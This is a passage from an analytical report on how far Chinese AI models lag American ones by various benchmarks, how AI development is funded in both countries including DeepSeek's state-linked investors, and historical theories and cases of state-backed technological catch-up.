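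CAISI committed to the whole set of tests before seeing the results, which is a good answer to the suspicion that it picked tests V4 would fail. It also ran V4 with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. On four of the six tests where the models are close, GPT-5.5 scores 96% or more, so those four tests could hardly have shown a large gap even if there was one.

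I would not put the same trust in the single number for ability, some critics might add, and here the reply is weaker.

The method assumes that a model's strengths all fit on one scale, so a model that is very good at web pages and poor at mathematics gets a middling score that describes neither skill. CAISI chose this simple version partly because it predicts results well. But the eight-month gap is an average across skills, and V4 could be much closer in some and further behind in others.

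CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also makes the rules on selling AI chips to China. That could bias its estimates, though it is hard to say in which direction. A long lag suggests that the rules work, which is how Chris McGuire interpreted V4 for the Council on Foreign Relations, while a short lag helps officials who want stricter ones. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, it also measured how often the model repeated Communist Party positions and how many people had downloaded it, which are reasonable things for a government to ask about but unrelated to capability.

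DeepSeek wrote in its technical paper that V4 trailed the best models by "approximately 3 to 6 months", although it has an obvious interest in claiming a short lag. That is longer than the two months CAISI thought DeepSeek's published test results implied, and the upper figure is not far from CAISI's own estimate.

### How 3% and eight months can both be right

V4 and GPT-5.5 are 3 points apart on the OTIS mathematics test and 34 points apart on PortBench. Their unweighted average scores differ by 2 points across the three mathematics contests and by 14 points across all nine tests. The choice of tests changes the gap in points but not CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag.

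The gap looks small in mathematics because both models get almost everything right. By CAISI's formula, if V4 solves a task 97% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 99.8% of the time. The same difference in ability would give GPT-5.5 a 93% success rate on a harder task that V4 solves half the time.

A percentage also depends on where the scale begins. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index, on which the original GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 126 and GPT-5.5 scores 158. Three years of rapid progress raised the score by only 26%. Epoch AI found that the frontier has gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so eight months of progress adds about 9 points, or 6% of GPT-5.5's score.

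Stanford University's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7% in March 2026, which Caixin Global (2026) reported as near parity. The index's previous edition took its figure from Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. If the new figure also comes from Arena, the lead is about 40 points on a scale where the top models score around 1,500, and voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. These votes measure which answers people like, so they are less informative about hard problems where most voters can't tell which answer is correct.

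Bloomberg Intelligence, which produces research for investors, has reported a shrinking percentage gap between US and Chinese AI. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives 9% for May and 6% for June, apparently from LiveBench, a public benchmark whose makers regularly replace the questions. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Score gaps shrink as both sides approach full marks, so a fall from 9% to 3% does not mean that the lag in months also fell by two-thirds.

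China Daily, a state newspaper, puts the gap earlier in the year at 15%, while the July report gave an average of 10% to 15% over twelve months. The higher starting point makes the improvement look larger. The newspaper also quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who puts the lag at two to three months but cites no test. It includes a former head of a Chinese government research academy who thinks Chinese models are weaker at demanding reasoning and at using tools.

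### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, far more than any earlier open-weight model, and was the best model available for some tasks. The Decoder reported that it scored 1,679 on Arena's test of building web pages, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (1,631) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (1,618). It also beat Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's general text ranking. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* declared that America's commanding lead was gone.

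K3's 2.9% lead over Fable 5 on web pages, about the size of the American lead in Stanford's index, means that voters preferred K3's page roughly 57% of the time. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of expert-level mathematics problems, K3 solved about 39%, while some American models solved close to 90%.

Moonshot's own results did not cover that weakness. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) found that the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published included many tests of vision and agents, but none of hacking or long documents and very little serious mathematics. Even on these benchmarks, K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12, though it beat Opus 4.8 on 30.

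The choice of index changes the estimated lag by several months. The testing company Artificial Analysis scored K3 at 57 points in July, third in the world, and on that index the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 calculates a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. On Epoch's index, using a preliminary score for K3, the lag is 4.4 to 5.3 months. scaling01 prefers Epoch's index because it estimates how difficult each test is, whereas Artificial Analysis chooses its own weights and gives more than half the total to agents and short coding problems. That is a fair reason to prefer Epoch's index as a measure of general ability, though a business choosing a model for office work might reasonably prefer Artificial Analysis's.

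CAISI's joint testing of K3 with the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) covered only hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's software into working attacks. K3 never gained control of the target machine, the most serious outcome, while the best American models averaged 20 out of 41. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results reflect what those models are able to do rather than what a customer could get them to do.

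ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that Moonshot's K3 had fallen from third to ninth in the rankings by mid-September. In October Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reported that by 8 December no Chinese model was in the top ten, and that the best, MiniMax-M4, had 47 points, 18 behind Claude Fable 5.2.

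Huxiu compares those 18 points with a gap of four in January, but Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in the meantime. When it revised them earlier in the year, K3's score fell from 57 to 44 although the model had not changed (Schock, 2026, *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle*). The newest version gives 60% of its weight to private questions and 55% to complex work by agents. Some of the increase in the gap therefore comes from harder tests, which may well be better, rather than from changes at the labs.

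### What public tests miss

American labs sometimes withhold their best model from the public. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and in April the company offered it only to selected organisations. CAISI's May estimate covered only public models. Including Mythos Preview would not have changed the date on which American labs passed V4's level, so the estimate would still be eight months, but it would have raised the level Chinese labs had to reach to catch up. scaling01 projected from the trend in Chinese scores that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview about 11 months after its announcement, or nearly nine months if Moonshot and Z.ai kept up their faster pace.

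Moonshot seems to have beaten that forecast in hacking. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that K3.1 Pro did about as well on three new simulated networks as an Anthropic model from June. If the June model was at least as good as Mythos Preview, Moonshot took under seven months to match Preview. But the forecast was about general ability, not just hacking.

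Labs can also tune a model to widely used benchmarks, but not to private tests whose questions they have never seen. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, so its estimates of the gap may be too short. V4's results on the two private tests fit that pattern, but Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 came second only to Fable 5 on a private test of long office tasks. Tuning probably explains part of the difference between the short and long estimates.

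Chinese models may be further behind on long tasks than short tests suggest. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking tasks and seven months behind on a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. UK AISI treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence because it had fewer long tests. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, which would tend to overstate their lag. But UK AISI aims to warn defenders how soon dangerous abilities will spread, so it has some reason to stress a short lag.

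A model with cheap tokens may still be expensive per task if it uses a great many of them. Axios described K3 as 40% cheaper than Opus 4.8, but on the office tasks K3 cost more to run and took nearly an hour each. By December, according to Huxiu, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01 a task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08. Other Chinese models have been cheaper than GLM-5.4. K3.1 Pro cost $2.11 a task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and earlier in the year DeepSeek V4 Pro was far cheaper than its American equivalents. In UK AISI's tests, a long hacking run cost about $1.19 with V4 Pro and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5.

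### Whether the lag has changed since 2024

The same scores can produce different estimates of the lag, because scores rise in jumps as new models are released. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index in April 2026. It had passed GPT-5, which was eight months old and scored 150.0, but not Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months old and scored 153.5. One could fairly report a lag of either eight months or five. Epoch's figure for open-weight models in early 2026 is four months, because it treats a model as level with an older one unless the older one is significantly better. If Epoch required the newer model to score higher, the figure would be six months.

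Epoch AI found that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. The maximum dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. The minimum probably dates from around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models. The lag then grew again, and around the end of 2025 no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which was more than eight months old.

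| Date | Chinese or open-weight models | Source and measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| About January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | Epoch AI, general index | About 4 months |
| January–September 2025 | Leading open models | UK AISI, hacking | 6–10 months |
| End of 2025 | Best Chinese models | Epoch AI, general index | More than 8 months |
| January–May 2026 | Leading open models | Epoch AI, general index | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
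| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five areas | About 8 months |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, hacking | 4–7 months |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | scaling01, Epoch's index | 4.4–5.3 months |
| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | UK AISI, long hacking tasks | About 4 months |

Over the two years, the lag has stayed at roughly four to eight months. It grew during 2025 and shrank in the first half of 2026, but in mid-2026 it was no shorter than when R1 appeared. UK AISI also concluded in December that the gap in hacking had "broadly held" since July. The claim that Chinese labs have almost caught up is based mostly on percentages and on rankings from the weeks after a Chinese release.

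The newest figures suggest that the lag may be growing again. Huxiu reports that the best American score rose by 7 points in a little over a month, while the best Chinese score rose by 1. At that American pace, an 18-point gap would be about three months of progress, but the pace was probably exceptional, so the lag is probably longer. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Nine months would be at the upper end of the lags Chinese labs have had since 2024, and they have already recovered once from a lag of that size.

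## Who pays for AI development in the United States and China

Chinese labs narrowed the gap with their American rivals in the first half of 2026 with a small fraction of the money. In the United States, a few very profitable technology companies and private investors pay for most AI development. The Chinese state pays for a much larger share of its country's AI development than the US government does, but the money passes through so many banks, funds and city governments that nobody knows the exact total.

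### The American companies

Brookings puts the four big American companies' AI spending in 2026 at $650 billion, which now looks too low. Most of this is capital expenditure (buildings and equipment that last for years), chiefly on data centres and their chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Charles Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks how much the four companies tell shareholders they will spend.

| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
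|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Early guidance for 2027 points to further increases, and Charles Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely.

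These totals are only a rough guide to AI spending. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the third quarter, and the rest went on other things, such as warehouses. The totals also leave out some AI spending. Meta is putting up only a fifth of the expected $41 billion cost of two data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas. Other investors are paying the remaining $33 billion or so and will rent the buildings to Meta.

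The four companies have paid for most of this out of their profits, but their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. Amazon's went from a surplus of $14.8 billion to a deficit of $42.4 billion, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Alphabet lost about $500 billion in market value in one day after its October results, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Shareholders could therefore force a slowdown while the companies still have projects they want to fund. Microsoft did lower its spending plan by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

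OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so they need investors to pay the costs that revenue from customers doesn't yet cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the company's stock-market prospectus that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. Anthropic had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, about six times its cash, and future customers or investors will have to pay the difference.

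The same prospectus showed revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The loss involved little cash because Anthropic had sold investors notes that convert into shares, and accountants treat such notes as a debt that grows when the shares become more valuable. Anthropic's cash flow in the first half of the year was positive, at $3.9 billion.

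OpenAI told investors in October that its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had reached $50 billion. It was then seeking about $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rushes To Close $30 Billion Funding Round Ahead Of Anthropic's IPO*. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) put the amount raised by early November at $11 billion, which may be only part of the round. MGX, a technology fund that Abu Dhabi set up, was one of the investors in the October talks, so American labs can also have a government as a shareholder.

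### What American taxpayers contribute

The federal government buys relatively little AI. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The combined maximum of $800 million equals about eight hours of the big companies' capital spending. University research gets even less. That same month, for example, the National Science Foundation announced $100 million for a group of academic AI institutes.

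The tax system contributes much more. Under a law passed in July 2025, a company can deduct the full cost of new servers in the year it buys them. The federal tax rate on profits is 21%, so a sufficiently profitable company that buys $100 billion of servers pays $21 billion less tax that year. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would save $4.2 billion in the first year. The company pays the difference back later, when it has no deductions left, so the Treasury is in effect making an interest-free loan. More than 30 states also exempt data centre equipment from sales tax, and they do not recover that revenue later.

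The federal government also helps with land and power. In 2025 the Department of Energy picked four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, as places where private developers could build data centres, and the White House ordered agencies to issue permits faster. The developers pay for construction, but electricity companies often have to build power stations and lines for them. If a data centre closes early, households may be left paying for equipment that nobody needs.

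The US government has taken more direct financial risks with chip factories. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion in grants for them, and in August 2025 the Trump administration turned unpaid grants to Intel into a stake of about 10% in the company. AI labs have had no such support. When OpenAI's finance chief suggested in November 2025 that a federal guarantee might make it cheaper to borrow for chips, the company quickly withdrew the idea, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout. If the boom ends badly, shareholders would lose money first and lenders next, but it is uncertain whether the government would let several of the country's largest companies fail together.

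### Chinese companies and the Hong Kong listings

Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than it had spent in the previous ten years. That September, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said it would spend even more. The *Financial Times* reported in late 2025 that ByteDance was planning about 160 billion yuan of capital spending for 2026. Tencent's capital spending was 77 billion yuan in 2024, and the company spent less than planned in 2025 because it could not get enough chips.

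A third of Alibaba's original plan, plus the ByteDance and Tencent figures, comes to about 364 billion yuan, or $54 billion at mid-2026 exchange rates. The four American companies plan to spend more than 13 times as much in 2026. The Chinese figures cover different years and are partly out of date, so the true ratio may be lower, but no plausible correction would bring the two totals close.

Start-ups have had to look elsewhere for money. Z.ai listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange on 8 January 2026 and raised about $560 million. MiniMax listed there a day later and raised about $620 million. Z.ai had lost almost 3 billion yuan in 2024 on revenue of 312 million yuan, and MiniMax had lost $512 million in the first nine months of 2025 on revenue of $53 million.

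Investors bought the shares anyway. By mid-June the market valued Z.ai at $95 billion and MiniMax at $17.7 billion, according to Jiang and Chen, while Moonshot, which had not listed, was worth $30 billion. A rising share price brings a company more money only when it sells new shares. Z.ai could have raised nearly $5 billion, more than eight times the proceeds of its listing, by selling new shares equal to 5% of its June value. A listing also lets early backers, including state funds, eventually pass their risk to the public by selling their shares.

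### How Chinese state money reaches AI companies

Government guidance funds are the best-known channel for Chinese state investment. A ministry or city puts up part of the capital, and a manager raises the rest from state companies, banks and private investors, then buys stakes in companies in a favoured industry. If a company fails, the investors normally share the loss in proportion to what they put in, though some local governments have agreed to absorb more of it to attract private money. By the end of 2023 China had roughly 2,000 of these funds across all industries. Their fundraising targets totalled about 12 trillion yuan, but investors had committed only about 7 trillion.

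Cities used guidance funds to compete for businesses, often by requiring a company to open an office or factory locally in return for investment. In January 2025 the State Council told them to stop setting up funds for this purpose. It also said officials should judge a fund by its whole portfolio rather than by individual failures. Fund managers who might have to answer for every loss of state assets had good reason to avoid start-ups, most of which fail.

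The central government has larger funds. The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, buys stakes in chip companies and raised 344 billion yuan in its third round in 2024. The finance ministry is its largest shareholder, and the six biggest state banks supplied about a third of the money. In January 2025 the Big Fund helped create the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which has about 60 billion yuan. If the AI fund lost money on a company, part of the loss would fall on the Big Fund, and through it on the finance ministry and the banks.

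State banks also lend to AI companies directly. The companies have to repay these loans, but they benefit by getting a lower interest rate or a loan that a private bank would have refused. If a borrower fails, the bank takes the loss, and the government is the bank's main owner. In 2025 the finance ministry put 500 billion yuan of new capital into four large state banks, including Bank of China. Bad AI loans were not the reason, but if there were enough of them, the government would have to cover those losses too.

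Smaller companies can apply to a city for compute vouchers, which cover part of the cost of renting computing power. With a 30% voucher, a start-up that rents 10 million yuan of computing power pays 7 million, and the city pays the data centre the other 3 million. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of these vouchers in July 2025. The city gets no shares in return, so it can't recover the money even if the start-up becomes very valuable. Vouchers also bring customers to underused data centres that local governments encouraged.

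Some Chinese provinces and regions offer data centres cheaper electricity, but the savings are small compared with the cost of building and equipping a large site. In late 2025, Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were offering to cut data centres' power bills by up to half if they used Chinese chips, according to the *Financial Times*. A one-gigawatt site running all year uses about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours. At 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, halving its bill would save roughly 1.75 billion yuan, or $260 million, a year. The local government bears that cost, or passes it on to the grid company and its other customers. The site would cost tens of billions of dollars to build and equip, so a company that cannot afford the chips gains little from cheaper power.

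Local governments also buy shares in labs through investment companies they own. In March 2025, Z.ai raised more than 1 billion yuan from Hangzhou, 500 million from Zhuhai and 300 million from Chengdu. A city that invests this way carries the same risk as any other shareholder, which can be serious if it has large debts. The gains can also be large. After Z.ai's listing, these investments were worth, on paper, many times what the cities had paid.

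### How the state came to own part of DeepSeek

*DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reports that DeepSeek took no outside money while High-Flyer paid for everything. The Information attributes the change to DeepSeek's alarm at Anthropic's Mythos. In June 2026 DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan. Liang put in 20 billion yuan himself, and the largest outside investors were Tencent and the battery maker CATL. People had expected the Big Fund to lead the round, but it did not.

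The central government invested 1 billion yuan in DeepSeek through the National AI Industry Investment Fund, on better terms than the other outside investors received. According to EMSNow's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion*, the others had to join a partnership that Liang manages, and they cannot sell for five years. The national fund bought shares in DeepSeek itself, may sell them sooner, and can vote. In July the company register listed the fund as owning about 0.28% of DeepSeek and the partnership as owning 8.52%, the Shanghai newspaper *STAR Market Daily* reported in *DeepSeek首轮融资落地* (2026).

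Reports of DeepSeek's value in that round ranged from 320 billion to 400 billion yuan. The best evidence is a mandatory stock exchange filing by Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker that had invested through a fund. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026; the title's figure is in Singapore dollars) reports that that fund paid 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265%, which values the company at 351 billion yuan, or about US$52 billion. The national fund's purchase implies a value of 357 billion yuan, which is the same after allowing for rounding. The national fund evidently paid the ordinary price, so the state neither subsidised DeepSeek by overpaying nor received a discount.

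DeepSeek took in much more state money in November, when it raised roughly another 100 billion yuan. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* counts some of the investors among the country's most powerful state-backed institutions. The register, which *STAR Market Daily* examined in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026), lists 31 new partners in a second partnership. China Mobile and CITIC Securities each hold 7.65% of that partnership, a fund linked to the insurer China Life holds 4.78%, and China Telecom holds 2.87%. All four are state-controlled or have a state company as their main backer.

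The same newspaper reports that one private investor contributed 7.5 billion yuan for a 7.17% share of the partnership, which implies a total of about 105 billion yuan. China Mobile's share would then be about 8 billion yuan and China Telecom's 3 billion. DeepSeek's registered capital rose by 21.1%, so the new shares make up 17.4% of the company. If the partnership received all the new shares, DeepSeek was worth about 600 billion yuan ($90 billion), and the four state-backed investors together own about 4% of it. The national fund's direct stake would have shrunk to 0.23% unless it bought more shares.

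The Chinese state owns only a few per cent of DeepSeek, and most of that stake carries no control. Liang owns 99% of the company that runs the November partnership. One state investor stayed out because its rules did not allow it to join such a structure. Some others asked for better terms and found that the terms were not negotiable. An investor that could dictate to DeepSeek through its shares would be unlikely to have accepted these terms.

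The Chinese state can influence a company without owning shares in it. It licenses chatbots and could restrict exports of the best models. Small stakes have also brought influence. In 2021, a state-backed investor bought 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary and got a seat on its board. Under the reported terms of DeepSeek's deal, the national fund gets votes but no board seat.

DeepSeek plans to spend the money from its second round mainly on computing power, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026), and is building a large data centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. The two rounds together brought in about $23 billion, roughly a sixth of what Anthropic has raised. DeepSeek is also preparing to list in Shanghai. It has reportedly hired CITIC Securities, whose investment arm now owns part of DeepSeek, to arrange the share sale.

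### One trillion yuan in proportion

In January 2025 Bank of China promised the AI industry at least 1 trillion yuan of financial support over five years, or at least 200 billion yuan a year (then about $28 billion). The four American companies plan to spend 26 times that annual amount in 2026. In the third quarter they spent, on average, more than $28 billion every two weeks.

The comparison is useful mainly for showing that "one trillion" is less impressive than it sounds, but it doesn't measure the two countries' efforts. The bank is promising loans, bonds and equity for other people's projects, while the American companies are spending directly. If the bank lent all 200 billion yuan at 3% to companies that would otherwise have paid 5%, they would save 4 billion yuan a year in interest, or less than $600 million.

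The bank may also end up providing more or less than the 1 trillion yuan it promised, while the American companies had already spent over $515 billion of their planned 2026 budgets by the end of September. The totals announced for Chinese funds can be even less certain. In March 2025 Beijing announced a national venture capital fund that would bring in nearly 1 trillion yuan over 20 years, but that total includes local government and private money that officials only hoped to attract.

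The two totals also cover different things. Bank of China's includes the whole supply chain, from chips to robots, and the use of AI in other industries. The American total leaves out chip factories and most start-ups but includes Amazon's warehouses. Adding more announcements to either total soon leads to double counting. A data centre that Alibaba built with a loan from Bank of China would appear in both the bank's total and Alibaba's. Similarly, much of what Anthropic has promised to pay for computing will go to Google and Amazon, which are spending their own capital on the data centres.

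Prices also differ between the two countries. About 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking, and 35% on data centres. Suppose a Chinese company divides its money the same way, pays American prices for the equipment, and builds at half the American cost. Its $28 billion would then buy what costs about $38 billion in the United States. This advantage is modest, and it disappears if the company has to pay smugglers' prices for chips or buy slower ones.

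A broader estimate narrows the gap much more than these corrections do. In mid-2025 Bank of America analysts put China's total capital spending on AI for that year at 600 billion to 700 billion yuan ($84 billion to $98 billion), of which the government would supply about 400 billion yuan. The four American companies' capital spending in 2025 was roughly $400 billion, between four and five times as much. That ratio is a better comparison of the two countries than 26 to 1, although it still leaves out every other American company. The bank's estimate also suggests that the Chinese state paid for more than half of the country's AI investment, a far larger share than Washington pays, even with a generous count of tax relief.

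### What state shareholders cost a lab abroad

Foreign governments restricted DeepSeek before the Chinese state owned any of it. In early 2025 Italy blocked its chatbot, South Korea suspended new downloads, and Australia and Taiwan banned it from government devices. They were worried mainly about how DeepSeek handled users' data and about Beijing's power to demand that data. Chinese law gives Beijing this power regardless of who owns the company, so a state stake of a few per cent hardly changes the legal risk.

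Having China Mobile and China Telecom as shareholders makes the risk of using DeepSeek harder to dismiss. American regulators refused China Mobile a licence in 2019 and revoked China Telecom's in 2021, both on national security grounds, and the New York Stock Exchange delisted both companies in 2021. A bank's compliance department considering a contract with DeepSeek will now find both among its investors, and may well choose another supplier without looking closely at how many votes they have.

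Open models reduce the problem, because a foreign company can run DeepSeek's model on its own servers without sending DeepSeek any data, but the company also doesn't have to pay DeepSeek. The revenue most at risk therefore comes from selling access to models on the lab's own servers and from long contracts with cautious customers such as hospitals and governments. DeepSeek can probably afford to lose some of that revenue while it has $23 billion of new capital to draw on. MiniMax would find it much harder, since it earned more than 70% of its revenue outside mainland China before it went public.

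## What state backing has done for earlier late entrants

DeepSeek may lose some foreign customers because it has state shareholders, but many people in both countries assume that enough state money will eventually let Chinese labs catch up. Governments have tried many times to make an industry a world leader by funding it. Some of these industries did come to lead the world, while others made machines nobody wanted or built factories that never opened.

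### Three theories of catching up

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron made the classic argument for state help in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962). He held that a late starter develops differently from the pioneer. It can borrow technology that already works, so it may grow faster once it gets going. But it lacks things the pioneer built up slowly, such as capital and skilled managers, and needs some institution to make up for them. England industrialised largely through private markets. In Germany big banks gathered the capital, and in Russia, which was further behind, the state took on much of that role. According to Albert Fishlow's 2003 review of the book, Gerschenkron expected the most backward countries to show the most state intervention, the largest plants and the heaviest use of borrowed methods.

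China's guidance funds and state bank loans look like what Gerschenkron would have expected, but his argument holds only if money can replace whatever is missing. Tsarist Russia could buy foreign machinery. China's leading labs had plenty of willing investors in 2026, but their main shortage was of advanced chips, which the American government restricts regardless of price. Fishlow adds that the theory barely covers the interests that try to capture state support, or the many countries that intervened heavily and stayed poor.

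Borrowing also takes skill. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, two American economists, argued in 1989 that firms do research partly so that they can understand other people's research, an ability they called absorptive capacity. In their model, the knowledge a firm gains is

*z* = *M* + *γ*(*θS* + *T*),

where *M* is its own research, *S* is its rivals' research, *θ* is the share of that research that leaks out, and *T* is public knowledge, for example from universities. The fraction *γ* is how much of all this the firm can use, and it rises with *M*. Suppose 100 units of outside knowledge are available. A lab that does 10 units of research and can use 30% of the rest gains 40. If it does 20 units and can then use 50%, it gains 70, so ten more units of work have brought in 30.

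On this view, a subsidy helps a Chinese lab follow OpenAI only if the lab spends it on researchers and experiments. A city that pays a company to install another company's model is adding a user of AI, which may be its goal, but it isn't creating a competitor. Secrecy lowers *θ*, which leaves even a very capable follower with less to absorb.

Keun Lee, an economist at Seoul National University, is more interested in how a follower overtakes the leader. His *Economics of Technological Leapfrogging* (2019) describes the paradox that "you cannot catch up if you just keep catching-up". A firm that keeps imitating its rival stays behind, as does a lab that uses the leader's methods with fewer chips. Lee distinguishes three strategies. A latecomer can follow the leader's path with old, cheap technology, skip a stage and buy the newest technology, or create a new path by adopting the next technology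 before the leader does.

Lee advises latecomers to specialise in technologies with a short cycle, meaning that new patents mostly build on recent ones. Old knowledge loses its value quickly in these fields, so decades of experience protect the leader less. The next technology often starts out worse than the current one, and a leader with expensive factories has good reason to ignore it for a while. A latecomer has less to lose but usually needs subsidies to survive the early losses. Lee cites a patent comparison in which Huawei at first drew heavily on patents from Ericsson, the Swedish telecoms company, and later relied on them much less.

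AI has about as short a cycle as any technology, since a leading model can be obsolete within a year. In Lee's theory that favours China, but other parts of the theory fit AI less well. Entering a new technology early is supposed to be cheap because nobody yet produces on a large scale, but training a frontier model already takes a huge computing cluster. The leaders are also less trapped by their investments than a steelmaker with an old furnace. If somebody finds a better design than the Transformer, OpenAI can probably train it on most of the chips it already has.

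### Industries with something to copy

South Korea's memory chips are the usual example of successful catch-up. Samsung entered the business in 1983 with a 64-kilobit chip, using a design licensed from the American company Micron. *Catch-up Cycles and Changes in the Industry Leadership* counts Samsung's work on that chip and its 256-kilobit successor as stage-skipping, because the company did not start with older generations. The government offered cheap loans and protection, and from 1986 it paid more than half the cost of a joint project by Samsung, Hyundai and Goldstar (now LG) to develop a 4-megabit chip.

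That project cost only about $110 million over three years. Samsung's parent group put far more into factories and kept investing when chip prices collapsed in 1985. A trade agreement between the United States and Japan then pushed prices up, which helped Samsung become the world's largest memory maker by the early 1990s. The state's main contribution was probably the earlier decades of cheap credit, which had built industrial groups rich enough to lose money on chips for years. *What China’s HBM Catch-Up Should Teach Korea* (Castro and Kim, 2026) warns that the Chinese company CXMT is now narrowing South Korea's lead in the fast memory that AI chips need.

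Chinese solar companies also began by buying equipment they could not make, importing production lines from Europe and the United States in the 2000s. They sold most of their panels abroad, above all in Germany, where electricity customers were paying generous prices for solar power. Chinese cities supplied cheap land, and state banks lent enough to build far more factories than the market needed. Panel prices fell sharply, and the main Chinese subsidiary of Suntech, once the world's largest panel maker, went bankrupt in 2013.

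China now makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels, and one of its manufacturers, LONGi, has set world records for the efficiency of silicon cells. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2019) show in *China's Industrial Policy* that solar, steel and car output each grew 20- to 30-fold in 15 years, and attribute part of the growth to government policy.

The Chinese government has backed two generations of car technology. From the 1980s it made foreign carmakers form joint ventures with Chinese companies, so that the Chinese companies would learn to build petrol cars as good as their partners'. They mostly did not, and *Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) reviews research that found the policy had backfired.

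China did much better with electric cars. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated that government support totaled about $230 billion from 2009 to 2023, roughly half of it in sales tax exemptions. BYD, which started out making batteries, overtook Tesla in sales of fully electric cars in 2025. This is close to what Lee would predict, since batteries made much of the foreign companies' experience with engines irrelevant. The support was also expensive, and some bus makers collected subsidies for vehicles they never built.

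The Soviet Union failed to catch up in computing even though it had a clear target. In the late 1960s its leaders decided to build computers compatible with IBM's System/360, which had been on sale since 1965, and largely gave up on Soviet designs. The first copies reached customers six or seven years after the originals. By then IBM had moved on to the System/370, and the Soviet version of that was late by about the same amount.

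The decision had some merit because it gave Soviet engineers access to a large library of IBM software. But Western governments restricted sales of the equipment needed to make good components, and Soviet factories had to satisfy planners rather than customers. According to SUERF's *China in the race for technological leadership* (2025), the CIA concluded in 1969 that the Soviet technological gap with the West was vast and widening, and that a centrally planned economy would never close it.

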